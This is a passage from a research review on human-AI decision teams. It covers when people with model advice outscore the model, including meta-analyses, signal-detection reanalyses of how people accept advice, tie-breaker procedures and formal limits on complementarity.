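| Safety-related judgments, Sonnet | 12.7% | 15.5% | 65.3% | 78.0% |

People also added more than a second model would have. Their errors correlated with the models' errors at about 0.41, while the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini correlated at 0.60. On the held-out test questions, a perfect chooser would have scored 74.9 percent when choosing between the two models, and 78 or 79 percent when choosing between people and either model.

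These figures partly reflect how Shi and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70 percent, and often rejected others because models already did too well on them. The 12.7 percent is therefore evidence that people can correct a strong model on some safety-related tasks, but not of how common such tasks are. It also comes from three raters voting, and a single rater would probably add less. In Xu and colleagues' study, individuals were about 6 points less accurate than the majority.

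### Why routing captured so little

Shi and colleagues tested routing in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-model pairing. For each combination, they picked the rule that did best on the test questions, which favors routing. On average, routing still scored 0.3 points below the better of the human and the model alone.

Confidence gave some indication of whether an answer was right. A randomly chosen right answer from Sonnet had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 73 percent of the time. The figure was 68 percent for Gemini and 64 percent for agreement among the human raters. But overrides based on a signal this modest can easily be wrong as often as they are right.

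A rule that switched from Sonnet's answers to people's on half of the safety questions that only people got right would gain 6.4 points. It would lose that whole gain if it also switched on 41 percent of the questions that only Sonnet got right. On Xu and colleagues' questions, where the model had a larger lead, a rule that switched on half of the questions that only people got right would lose its gain if it also switched on just 16 percent of those that only the model got right.

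Calibration did not solve this. It can adjust stated confidence so that answers rated at 70 percent are right 70 percent of the time, but the rule still cannot separate the wrong answers to replace from the right ones with the same rating. Shi and colleagues also trained programs to predict errors from the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B. These programs helped on some datasets, but none consistently beat the better single source.

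### Help that removes human corrections

Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of help for raters. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, with reasons but no confidence scores. In the other, Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. The table shows how often the raters were right when the model was right and when it was wrong.

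| | All questions | Model wrong | Change when model right (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | – |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | – |
| Task divided by Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | +11.5 |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Without help, people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of the questions. When people saw Sonnet's candidate answers, that share fell to about 7.1 percent (20.6 percent of the 34.7 percent that Sonnet got wrong). Always choosing the correct answer when either the person or Sonnet had it would then give a score of about 72.4 percent instead of 78.0. The divided task also left people with less to add to the model, even though it made them more accurate.

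When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose one of the candidates picked the right one only 11 percent of the time on a lie-detection dataset and 16 percent on one about emotional intelligence. Choosing at random among three would have been right a third of the time. The raters did not know which answer Sonnet preferred, so the wrong answers probably seemed more convincing to them as well. When Gemini divided the task, it often left people little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, it filled in 96 percent of the parts.

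Some of the loss may come from poor advice. The assistants could not search the web, but the models used for comparison could on two of the datasets. On one of those two datasets, Sonnet's candidate answers lowered people's accuracy by 26 points. Shi and colleagues describe the comparisons between kinds of help as observational, so differences between the groups of raters could explain part of the change.

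### Headroom that exists and headroom that people can find

Sonnet got 34.7% of the safety-related questions wrong, so its score could rise by at most 34.7 points. Unaided people correctly answered questions worth 12.7 of those points, and both were wrong on the remaining 22. Always choosing the right answer when either had it would gain the full 12.7 points, but that requires the answer key. A real person or routing rule has to identify those questions from signs such as confidence, a citation or an implausible detail, and these signs often fail on those questions.

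The physicians using CORA lost more by rejecting correct advice than they gained by rejecting wrong advice. The raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers failed to make many of the corrections they would have made on their own.

To beat the model alone, a method has to preserve people's independent corrections and identify which of their disagreements with the model are worth acting on. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for a person's judgment before showing advice, or showing evidence without the model's verdict. They cite an earlier fact-checking study in which people who saw search results and evidence without a verdict relied on the model more appropriately. In the kidney and CORA trials, having people answer first was not enough by itself.

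## The pooled evidence from 106 experiments

The experiments described so far differ in their tasks, models and participants, and some are exceptions to the usual ordering. Pooling many studies can show how general the ordering is. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with a model did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the person and the model scored higher alone.

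### Results against each partner

Vaccaro and colleagues began with 5,126 papers and kept 74. To be included, a paper had to report scores for people alone, the model alone and the two together. Many of the 106 experiments in these papers had several conditions or measures, so they supplied 370 results in total. The experiments include Bansal and colleagues' review and LSAT tasks, so the pooled figures partly repeat evidence already described.

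The researchers used Hedges' g to compare accuracy, error and quality on one scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points lower. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| | Results | Team against the better partner | Team against people alone | Team against the model alone |
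|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | +0.64 | +0.30 (not significant) |
| Model better alone | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 | −0.53 |
| People better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 | +2.20 |

(When the model is the better partner, the first and third comparisons are the same, and when people are better, the first and second are. The figures differ slightly because the researchers estimated each column separately.)

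The average of −0.23, with a 95 percent interval from −0.39 to −0.07, compares teams with whichever did better alone, the people or the model. People did better in a third of the results, so the figure is not an average shortfall against the model. Across all 370 results, teams scored slightly above the model alone, but the difference was not significant. Teams scored clearly below the model only where it was more accurate than people, as in the hotel-review experiments and four of the seven clinician studies.

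Explanations, confidence displays and the type of participant made no significant difference to how well teams did compared with the better partner alone. The average effect was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them. It was −0.12 with a confidence display and −0.29 without one, so these displays may help modestly, but the data don't confirm it. Experts and non-experts both averaged −0.23.

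The effect varied with the type of task, averaging −0.27 on decision tasks, in which people chose among options or gave a number, and +0.19 on creation tasks, in which they produced something open-ended such as a text. The difference between the two was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not, and only 34 results came from such tasks.

### Why teams gained when people were better

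If a team's score were just the average of its partners' scores, the team would do worse than the better partner in every experiment. With one partner at 70 percent and the other at 80, it would score 75 percent, whether the person or the model was better. Averaging could explain the losses in experiments where the model was better, but not the gains in experiments where people were better. For those teams to score above both partners, people must have had some skill in choosing when to follow the model.

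Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the model at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgment over the model's. People made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems, so this skill could explain much of the result.

But the same pattern can arise without any difference in skill. In the small-bowel study described earlier, clinicians whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice 34 percent of the time, and those whose first answer was right switched to wrong advice 15 percent of the time. Suppose people always switch at these rates on a two-answer task, keep any answer the model shares, and make errors that are independent of the model's. The more accurate partner is then the only one right in 24 percent of cases, and the less accurate partner in 14 percent.

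| | Person alone | Model alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person more accurate | 80% | 70% | 81.2% |
| Model more accurate | 70% | 80% | 76.1% |

The people in both rows are equally good at telling right advice from wrong. Their reluctance to switch answers helps them keep their own right answers when they are more accurate than the model, but makes them reject the model's right answers when it is more accurate. The pooled pattern is therefore consistent with the hypothesis about better judgment but doesn't establish it.

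### Hotel reviews, satellite images and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate their hypothesis with an experiment from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), which used the same design for three tasks. Cabrera, Perer and Hong recruited 225 Mechanical Turk workers, 25 for each condition of each task. The workers judged hotel reviews from the same collection that Lai and Tan used, or sorted satellite images or photographs of birds into ten categories.

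| Task | People alone | Model alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Satellite images | about 90% | 73% | No significant change from people alone |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The team scored below the model alone on reviews, where the model was better than people, but did better than either alone on birds, where people were better. The model's accuracy, the display and the pool of participants were the same for both tasks, so this comparison has fewer confounding differences than one between unrelated studies. The tasks still differed in other ways, including the number of possible answers.

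The details are less favorable to the hypothesis. Each participant saw 30 cases, and the researchers simulated a model that got 22 of them right. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five from one weak group and one of five from another. For reviews, the weak groups were very short texts and texts with more than three exclamation marks. The researchers told participants that the model was 90 percent accurate. Some participants also saw a note on each case from a weak group, saying, for example, that the model was 20 percent accurate on reviews of this type.

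The team scores of 69 and 90 percent appear to come from participants who saw these notes, since they match the differences that Cabrera and colleagues report for that group. Without the notes, the model's answers did not significantly change overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. On two kinds of woodpecker, a group where the model was weak, people who saw only the model's answer did significantly worse than people working alone. They were better than the model at identifying birds, but they followed it when they should have trusted themselves. People who saw the notes did not show this drop in accuracy.

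The results with satellite images give the hypothesis more support. Cabrera and colleagues report that people were accurate enough to correct the model's systematic errors without any notes. People alone were already right about 90 percent of the time, so there was little to gain from the notes.

On the hotel reviews, people made poor use of the notes. A review is either genuine or fake, so someone who reads that the model is usually wrong about a type of review should choose the opposite answer. Reversing the model's answers on all ten marked reviews and copying them on the rest would have given 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 right answers out of 30, or 87 percent. People who saw the notes did no better on the marked reviews than people who did not, but gained by following the model more often on the unmarked ones.

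### How far the averages can be trusted

Results varied widely between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7 percent of the variation in how teams did against the better partner was due to something other than sampling error. If true effects follow a bell-shaped distribution with the spread they estimate, the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie anywhere from about −2.4 to +1.9, so the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular hospital or court.

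This collection includes 315 results from decision tasks scored by accuracy. The team scored below the model alone in 150 of them (48 percent) and above both the person alone and the model alone in 140 (44 percent).

These shares depend on which tasks researchers chose, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that those tasks may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory. If more researchers had picked tasks on which people beat the model, the average could have been positive. Comparing the team with whichever partner scored higher also makes the team look slightly worse, because in a small experiment that partner may have scored higher partly by luck. Publication bias would more likely make the team look better, since journals may prefer successes. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of it in the comparison with the better partner, but they did in the comparison with people alone,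 so the +0.64 may be too high.

Teams' average score relative to the better partner rose from −0.56 in 2020 and −0.47 in 2021 to +0.01 in 2022 and +0.11 in 2023. A more likely explanation than improved team design is that later experiments more often used models that were weak compared with the participants. Between 2020 and 2022, teams' average score relative to the model alone rose from −0.21 to +0.82, while their benefit over people alone hardly changed.

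Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work in advance. The average effect was +0.22, which was not statistically significant. In one experiment, a model learned to classify images and to predict how well a person would classify each one. It classified the images on which its predicted accuracy was higher than the person's and passed the rest to the person. The combination was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the person alone and 75 percent for the model alone. In another, people edited summaries that a model had drafted, and the results were slightly worse than summaries people wrote without the model.

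### Learning and feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the average understates how well people can do with a model, because most experiments gave them no chance to learn when the model is likely to be wrong. They reread all 74 papers and found that the typical study had a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and that only ten studies told people whether each answer was right.

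The table shows their estimates of how teams did against the better partner, with 95 percent intervals.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Results with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Feedback was associated with better results, especially when people also saw explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn which ones accompany right answers. This would account for the average effect of explanations, which could combine a benefit in some experiments with harm in others.

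The evidence is tentative. Both intervals for feedback include zero, and the estimate for feedback with explanations uses only 24 results. None of the studies varied feedback alone. The association kept its direction when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each of the original study's moderators in turn, but other differences could still explain it. For example, Bansal and colleagues' review tasks combined feedback with a bonus for beating the model.

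Berger and colleagues examined learning directly in three studies that had published case-by-case results. Where people had useful signals to learn from, they came to agree more with a model that was better than they were, but agreeing more can at best raise their scores to the model's. Feedback is harder to provide outside the laboratory. A crowdworker can learn at once whether a review was fake, while a judge who detains a defendant never finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

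### Newer pooled results

Almost all the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis predate current language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the figures. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

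Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9 percent, included a score for the AI alone, so most experiments on generative AI cannot show whether a person working with the model did better than the model alone. Among the experiments that can, dividing the work between person and AI was associated with better results relative to whichever of the two scored higher alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

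The medical evidence is much thinner. Wang and colleagues could pool diagnostic accuracy results from only two studies. They estimated that clinicians with a language model were 1.59 times as likely to be right as clinicians alone, but the interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is too wide to be useful.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, November 2026) gives an example of people improving on a stronger model. It used data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone were right 55.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o alone 71 percent. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, putting them above the model alone. People also improved on questions that the model could not solve alone.

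Conversation may explain why these results differ from those with one-way advice. A person can ask the model to check a step or try another approach, and may then get a better answer than the one the model was scored on. For comparison, Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to Bansal and colleagues' data, where people saw a fixed recommendation. There, people with advice did worse than people alone on every item the model got wrong. The teams achieved only 21 to 38 percent of the gain available from always choosing correctly between the person's answer and the model's. When the analysis treated the items as a sample from a larger set, the teams' lead over both the person alone and the model alone held for the two review tasks but not for the LSAT questions, where it may have depended on the particular questions.

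Conversation is not enough by itself, since the physicians who chatted with GPT-4 in Goh and colleagues' trial scored far below it.

### Whether a team should have to beat the model

Researchers disagree about what a score below the model's should mean in practice. Vaccaro and colleagues say that most people who praise human-AI teams assume the combination beats either partner, because otherwise one could simply use the better one. On the measures in their 106 experiments alone, using the better partner would on average have been the right choice. In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the study, Vaccaro advises leaving some tasks entirely to people and others entirely to AI. On this view, there must be a reason other than accuracy to use a team that scores below its model.

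Vaccaro and colleagues accept that such justifications exist, for example where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Average accuracy also counts minor and severe errors equally. Suppose that in 1,000 cases a model makes 100 minor errors and 10 severe ones, while people using it make 130 minor errors and 5 severe ones. The team is less accurate, but it does less harm if a severe error is more than six times as harmful as a minor one.

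Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, reject complementary performance as the main standard and treat it as one of several signs that a way of making decisions is reliable. A person who always defers to a perfect model decides reliably but cannot outscore it, so complementary performance is not necessary for reliability. It is not sufficient either, because an unskilled person and a poor model can score higher together than either does alone and still be wrong most of the time. A good overall score can also hide high error rates for a particular group of patients or defendants, and a small gain may not justify the extra time and attention it takes.

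Ferrario and colleagues would also ask whether anyone has tested the team under the conditions in which it will work, whether it still performs as well when the cases change or the model is updated, and who is responsible for mistakes. A score on a fixed test set provides little of this information, which a patient or regulator would need when deciding whether to accept a team's output, even if the team had beaten its model in an experiment.

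These arguments describe benefits that a person might bring, but a particular team may not deliver them. Keeping a person involved because conditions may change helps only if people notice the change and respond well, and Liu and colleagues' participants never beat the model by a significant margin on unfamiliar cases. Likewise, a hospital that keeps doctors in charge to prevent rare, severe errors can count how many of those errors the doctors catch. Accountability is different, because a legal duty to have a judge decide does not depend on the judge outscoring the model. Comparing their scores still shows how much accuracy the court loses by having the judge decide.

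## How selective a person must be to improve on a better model

A person can score above a more accurate model only by rejecting its wrong answers at a higher rate than its right ones. The ratio needed between the two rates depends on how accurate the person and the model each are. In a reanalysis of ten datasets, people rejected wrong advice about 1.2 times as often as right advice. That is enough to improve on a model that is barely more accurate than the person, but people reading hotel reviews would have needed a ratio of 6.4.

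### How often people changed their answers

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. Doctors had judged skin and colon lesions. Other participants had judged beer, book and hotel reviews, possible deepfake videos, political headlines, and whether offenders would be rearrested. The judgments of reviews and colon lesions come from experiments described earlier. On average, the models were right 77 percent of the time.

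People disagreed with the model in about a third of cases. The table shows what they did next.

| | Share of all cases | Adopted the model's answer | Kept their own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right, person wrong | 21% | 34% | 66% |
| Model wrong, person right | 13% | 20% | 80% |

At these rates, people would override the model rightly in about 10.4 of every 100 cases and wrongly in about 13.9. They would score 3.5 points below the model if they never changed an answer they shared with it. To match the model while still keeping 80 percent of their right answers, they would have had to adopt right advice half the time instead of a third.

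The rates are approximate. In six datasets, people answered, saw the advice and answered again, so the researchers could count the changes. In the other four, separate groups worked with and without advice, and the researchers inferred the rates by comparing the groups. If 40 percent of unaided people disagreed with a right answer and 30 percent of advised people did, the researchers inferred that a quarter of those who would otherwise have disagreed had accepted it. They set any rate below zero or above one to zero. The hotel data have only five judgments per review in each group, so many of those estimates are noisy.

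The 80 percent figure may also overstate how well people resisted wrong advice. In the headline study, ChatGPT was unsure about 65 percent of the true headlines, and the researchers counted "unsure" as wrong advice. Someone who ignored an "unsure" answer could therefore appear to have resisted a mistake.

Other studies have also found that people are slow to adopt advice. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment responded too little to AI predictions, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgment. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (University of Milano-Bicocca, 2026) describes a study that reached a similar conclusion about advice in general.

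### Two reasons for using advice badly

People can use advice badly because they cannot tell right advice from wrong, or because they are too willing or too reluctant to accept advice in general. Berger and colleagues separate these two causes with signal detection theory, a standard way of describing how people distinguish a signal from noise.

Suppose that each piece of advice seems more or less convincing. Right advice is more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap, so some wrong advice seems better than some right advice. The person accepts anything above a personal cutoff. The distance between the two averages, called *d′*, measures how well the person can tell right advice from wrong. The position of the cutoff, called *c*, measures reluctance. A positive *c* means that the person tends to reject advice, and a negative *c* that the person tends to accept it. Both come from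 the acceptance rates:

- *d′* = *z*(right advice accepted) − *z*(wrong advice accepted)
- *c* = −½ × [*z*(right advice accepted) + *z*(wrong advice accepted)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. With acceptance rates of 34 and 20 percent, *d′* is 0.43 and *c* is 0.63. This *d′* is low. Someone with that value, given one right and one wrong piece of advice, would find the right one more convincing about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. The positive *c* shows that people were also reluctant to take advice, although the models were usually right when they disagreed with the person.

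### The ratio needed to beat the model

Let *h* be the person's accuracy alone and *m* the model's. Berger and colleagues use a formula for the accuracy of people with advice. It assumes that the person and the model make errors independently and that people never change an answer that matches the model's. "Rejected" and "accepted" refer only to advice that differs from the person's own answer.

- team accuracy = *h* × *m* + *h* × (1 − *m*) × share of wrong advice rejected + (1 − *h*) × *m* × share of right advice accepted

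The first term covers cases where both are right, the second covers right answers that the person keeps, and the third covers errors that the model corrects. Subtracting the model's accuracy gives:

- accuracy gain = *h* × (1 − *m*) × share of wrong advice rejected − (1 − *h*) × *m* × share of right advice rejected

The gain is positive when:

- share of wrong advice rejected ÷ share of right advice rejected > [(1 − *h*) ÷ *h*] × [*m* ÷ (1 − *m*)]

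The right-hand side is the model's odds of being right divided by the person's odds. The hotel-review classifier's odds were about 6.7 to 1 and the readers' odds were about even, so readers had to reject wrong advice 6.4 times as often as right advice. If the person and the model are equally accurate, the required ratio is 1. If the person is more accurate, even rejecting advice at random beats the model, though the team may still score below the person alone.

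The table applies this condition to the earlier experiments. Its fifth column shows what the accuracy gain would be if people rejected 80 percent of wrong advice and 66 percent of right advice, a ratio of 1.2. Those are the average rates across the ten datasets.

| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Ratio needed | Gain at average rates (points) | People with advice, against the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
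| Hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 6.4 | −22.8 | Below |
| Biographies, in-distribution | 63.5% | 84.1% | 3.0 | −12.2 | Below |
| Biographies, out-of-distribution | 68.4% | 76.6% | 1.5 | −3.2 | Below |
| ICPSR, in-distribution | 60.9% | 68.4% | 1.4 | −2.3 | Below |
| LSAT questions | 58% | 65% | 1.35 | −1.8 | Above |
| COMPAS, in-distribution | 60.0% | 65.5% | 1.3 | −0.7 | Below |
| Beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 1.15 | +0.5 | Above |
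| COMPAS, out-of-distribution | 54.5% | 56.1% | 1.07 | +2.3 | Below |
| ICPSR, out-of-distribution | 55.9% | 55.0% | 0.96 | +4.1 | No significant difference |

These ratios follow from the formula and the reported accuracies; neither Berger and colleagues nor the original studies published them. The average ratio of 1.2 predicts the right direction in six of the nine rows. It is wrong for the LSAT questions and the younger COMPAS defendants, and inconclusive for the younger ICPSR defendants. Among the six, the in-distribution COMPAS cases and the beer reviews are weak evidence because they need ratios so close to 1.2 that a small change in either accuracy could reverse the prediction. The hotel reviews and the in-distribution biographies are a better test, because no plausible average would have predicted a gain there.

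The predicted loss is also about right for the hotel reviews. A loss of 22.8 points would give a score of 64.2 percent, and people who saw only the classifier's answer scored 61.9 percent. People who also saw a heatmap made about 3.4 right and 17.9 wrong overrides per 100 cases. If their unaided accuracy would have been the same whether the classifier was right or wrong, then of the advice they disagreed with, they rejected about 51 percent when it was wrong and 42 percent when it was right, a ratio that is also about 1.2.

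### Rejecting less advice

The ratio depends on the cutoff as well as on *d′*. A person who rejects only the least convincing advice will catch fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their rejections will be justified.

Suppose the ICPSR participants had the average *d′* of 0.43 but lowered their cutoff until they accepted half of the wrong advice. They would accept about 67 percent of the right advice, and their ratio would rise from 1.2 to 1.5. That exceeds the 1.4 they needed for in-distribution cases, so they would beat the model by about 0.7 points. This estimate is optimistic for ICPSR because people there agreed slightly more often with wrong predictions than with right ones.

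The same approach would be useless for the hotel reviews. With a *d′* of 0.43, readers could reach a ratio of 6.4 only by rejecting fewer than one in 10,000 of the wrong answers they disagreed with. The gain over copying the classifier would be too small to measure.

### Why the LSAT prediction failed

The LSAT participants were more selective than average. Riedl and Weidmann pooled everyone who had advice and divided the questions by whether the model's answer was right. Their figures imply the following scores.

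| LSAT questions | People alone | People with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (13 questions) | 58% | 83% |
| Model wrong (7 questions) | 59% | 44% |

People working alone did about equally well on both groups of questions, so the assumption of independent errors is reasonable here. Assuming advice only moved people toward the model's answer, they kept 76 percent of their right answers when the model was wrong and rejected 41 percent of its right advice. The ratio of these two rates is about 1.8, well above the 1.35 they needed. The same calculation for the beer reviews gives about 2.0, which explains why those participants gained around 5 points instead of the predicted 0.5.

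The confidence scores shown in both tasks may have helped. The LSAT calculation is less exact than the one for beer reviews because each question had four options, so advice could also move someone from one wrong answer to another. The LSAT gain may depend on the questions used. For LSAT questions in general, Riedl and Weidmann estimate a gain of 4.2 points over the better of the person and the model, with a 95 percent interval from −2.1 to 9.9.

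People may also be more selective when they can talk with a model. Riedl and Weidmann examined 1,395 answers from people who had first disagreed with a chat model's usual answer. They added the share of their own right answers that people kept to the share of the model's right answers that people adopted. Anyone who decides without regard to who is right will score 1. The chat users scored 1.47, while the rates from the ten datasets add up to 1.14 (0.80 + 0.34). The comparison is loose because Riedl and Weidmann inferred the model's answer from separate tests of the same question, and the model may have answered differently in conversation.

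### Ratios in the medical studies

Some of the medical studies published counts of disagreements, so their ratios do not depend on assuming that errors are independent. The ratio needed is the number of disagreements the model got right divided by the number the clinician got right. The table covers the studies in which the model was more accurate than unaided clinicians.

| Study | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Ratio reached | Ratio needed |
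|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 91% | 84% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 85% | 66% | 1.29 | 1.35 |
| Bleeding in colonoscopy videos | 85% | 63% | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 86% | 59% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Skin-disease questions, CORA | 65% | 36% | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Kidney cases, GPT-5 | 99% | 52% | 1.9 | 2.6 |

Physicians using the two language-model systems were the most selective in the table, but they also needed the highest ratios. The kidney physicians already rejected nearly all wrong advice, so to reach the ratio of 2.6 they needed, they had to reject no more than 38 percent of the right advice. The knee radiologists needed a ratio of only 1.3, but they rejected right and wrong advice at almost the same rate.

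### Two people and no advice

Berger and colleagues tested the arrangement that Cabitza and colleagues had examined for knee scans, and called it a "hybrid confirmation tree". Nobody sees the model's answer, and a second person breaks the tie when the first person and the model disagree.

The researchers used existing judgments that people had made without advice. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people and calculated how often the procedure would have been right. They then compared the result with the accuracy of single people who had received advice.

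The procedure scored higher in all ten datasets, with advantages ranging from about 0.3 points for beer reviews to 6.6 for hotel reviews. The 95 percent interval excluded zero in six of them. The pooled advantage was 4.45 points (interval 3.73 to 5.27), but more than 60 percent of the cases came from the rearrest study, where the advantage was 5.8 points. The unweighted average of the ten estimates is 3.4 points.

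The second person sided with the model in 71 percent of the disagreements in which the model was right, about twice as often as people adopted correct advice. But the second person rejected only 47 percent of the model's wrong answers, while people given advice rejected 80 percent. The net effect was positive because the models were right more often than wrong.

The signal detection formulas give a *d′* of 0.48 for the second person, close to the 0.43 for people with advice, while *c* changes much more, from 0.63 to −0.31. By this calculation, tie-breakers were hardly better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, and their advantage came mainly from having no first answer of their own to defend.

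Berger and colleagues also compared the tie-breaker procedure with 16 groups that had seen explanations. The procedure was clearly more accurate in 11 comparisons, but three of those were with hotel-review readers who had seen highlights or examples without the classifier's answer. It was about equal in two comparisons and worse in three, all with hotel-review groups that did see the answer. People who also read about the classifier's 87 percent accuracy scored 6 points higher than the procedure. When unaided readers score close to chance, a second reader adds little, and persuading the first to copy the model works better.

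### The cost and the choice of tie-breaker

A second person had to judge between 20 percent of cases, for colon lesions seen by experts, and 49 percent, for hotel reviews. If errors are independent, the average number of people needed per case is:

- people per case = 2 − [*h* × *m* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *m*)]

The formula gives 1.49 for the hotel reviews, which matches the simulation. The comparison with advice is uneven because one approach uses a single person and the other uses up to two. Berger and colleagues acknowledge the need for extra people and suggest saving the most skilled ones for the disputed cases.

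To test that idea, they sorted people in five studies into thirds by their accuracy without advice. The table shows how many points each pairing gained or lost compared with giving advice to the first person.

| First person | Second person from the lowest third | Second person from the middle third | Second person from the highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Middle third | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
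| Highest third | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

A weak tie-breaker was worse than advice at every level, so the benefit depends heavily on who settles the disputes. The figures for strong tie-breakers are probably too high, because the researchers used the same unaided judgments to rank people and to score the procedure. Some people had judged only about a dozen cases, so part of the top third's apparent skill was luck. A hospital that chose its tie-breakers on past results would gain less.

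### The tie-breaker procedure against the model alone

Outscoring people with advice is easier than outscoring the model. In the datasets where people with advice scored below the model, the tie-breaker procedure narrowed the gap, and where they scored above it, the procedure extended their lead. At the average rates, the procedure would roughly match the model, because the second person's ratio was 0.47 ÷ 0.29, or about 1.6, and matching the model at disagreement rates of 21 and 13 percent also requires a ratio of about 1.6. Individual tasks could still be far from that average. On the hotel reviews, the procedure would have scored about 18 points below the classifier.

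In theory it should do better. Under this procedure, two people must independently reject the model's answer to overturn it. If everyone's errors are independent, the second person is right in a share *h* of disputes whoever was right before, which gives a ratio of *h* ÷ (1 − *h*). Putting this into the earlier condition shows that the procedure beats the model when:

- [*h* ÷ (1 − *h*)]² > *m* ÷ (1 − *m*)

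Two people who are each right 80 percent of the time have individual odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying their odds gives 16 to 1, or about 94 percent, so together they could improve on any model that is right less often than that. If each person is right only 60 percent of the time, the threshold falls to about 69 percent.

In practice, people and the model err on the same cases too often for this. Tie-breakers were right 71 percent of the time when the model was right and 47 percent when it was wrong. If their errors were independent of the model's, the two rates would be equal.

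Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested the same procedure in *The hybrid confirmation tree* on six datasets, including ones on skin cancer, rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. The procedure was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgments. But it was less accurate than the model alone on all six datasets, even for rearrest, where the model was only slightly more accurate than one person. In five of the six, people's judgments were more similar to one another's than to the model's, so a second person often repeated the first person's mistake.

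Using a second model to break ties would save human effort. But in the safety-related judgments described earlier, Shi and colleagues found that the majority answer of unaided people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of eight datasets. A tie-breaker also has to keep the first model's right answers, and Gemini could be better at this because it was more accurate overall than people.

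## Mathematical limits on combining human and model judgments

The selectivity condition in the previous section assumes that the person and the model each have a single accuracy across all cases. But both are more accurate on some kinds of case than others, and a team could gain by relying on each where it is stronger. Theorists have worked out when this can succeed, first for simple weighted combinations and then for any fixed rule.

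### Types of case with different error rates

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) divide cases into types, such as clear scans and blurred ones. Within each type, the person and the model each have their own average error. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) explains that a type is a region of cases, not a single prediction. Neither the person nor the model has to be able to recognize the types.

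Donahue and colleagues assume that the team's error on each type lies between the person's and the model's. That makes it a weighted average:

- team's error on a type = *w* × person's error + (1 − *w*) × model's error

The weight *w* runs from 0 for copying the model to 1 for ignoring it. Subtracting the team's error from the model's and adding up the types gives the team's advantage over the model:

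- advantage = sum over types of [share of cases × *w* × (model's error − person's error)]

If *w* is the same for every type, the advantage is *w* times the difference between the model's average error and the person's, which is negative whenever the model is better on average. The same holds with the roles reversed, so a team with fixed weights never beats its better member. A team can beat a better model only if the person has the lower error on some type of case and gets enough extra weight there for the gains to exceed the losses elsewhere.

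Donahue and colleagues give three examples in which doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. In all three, the doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the model by 0.50. The patients are split evenly between two types.

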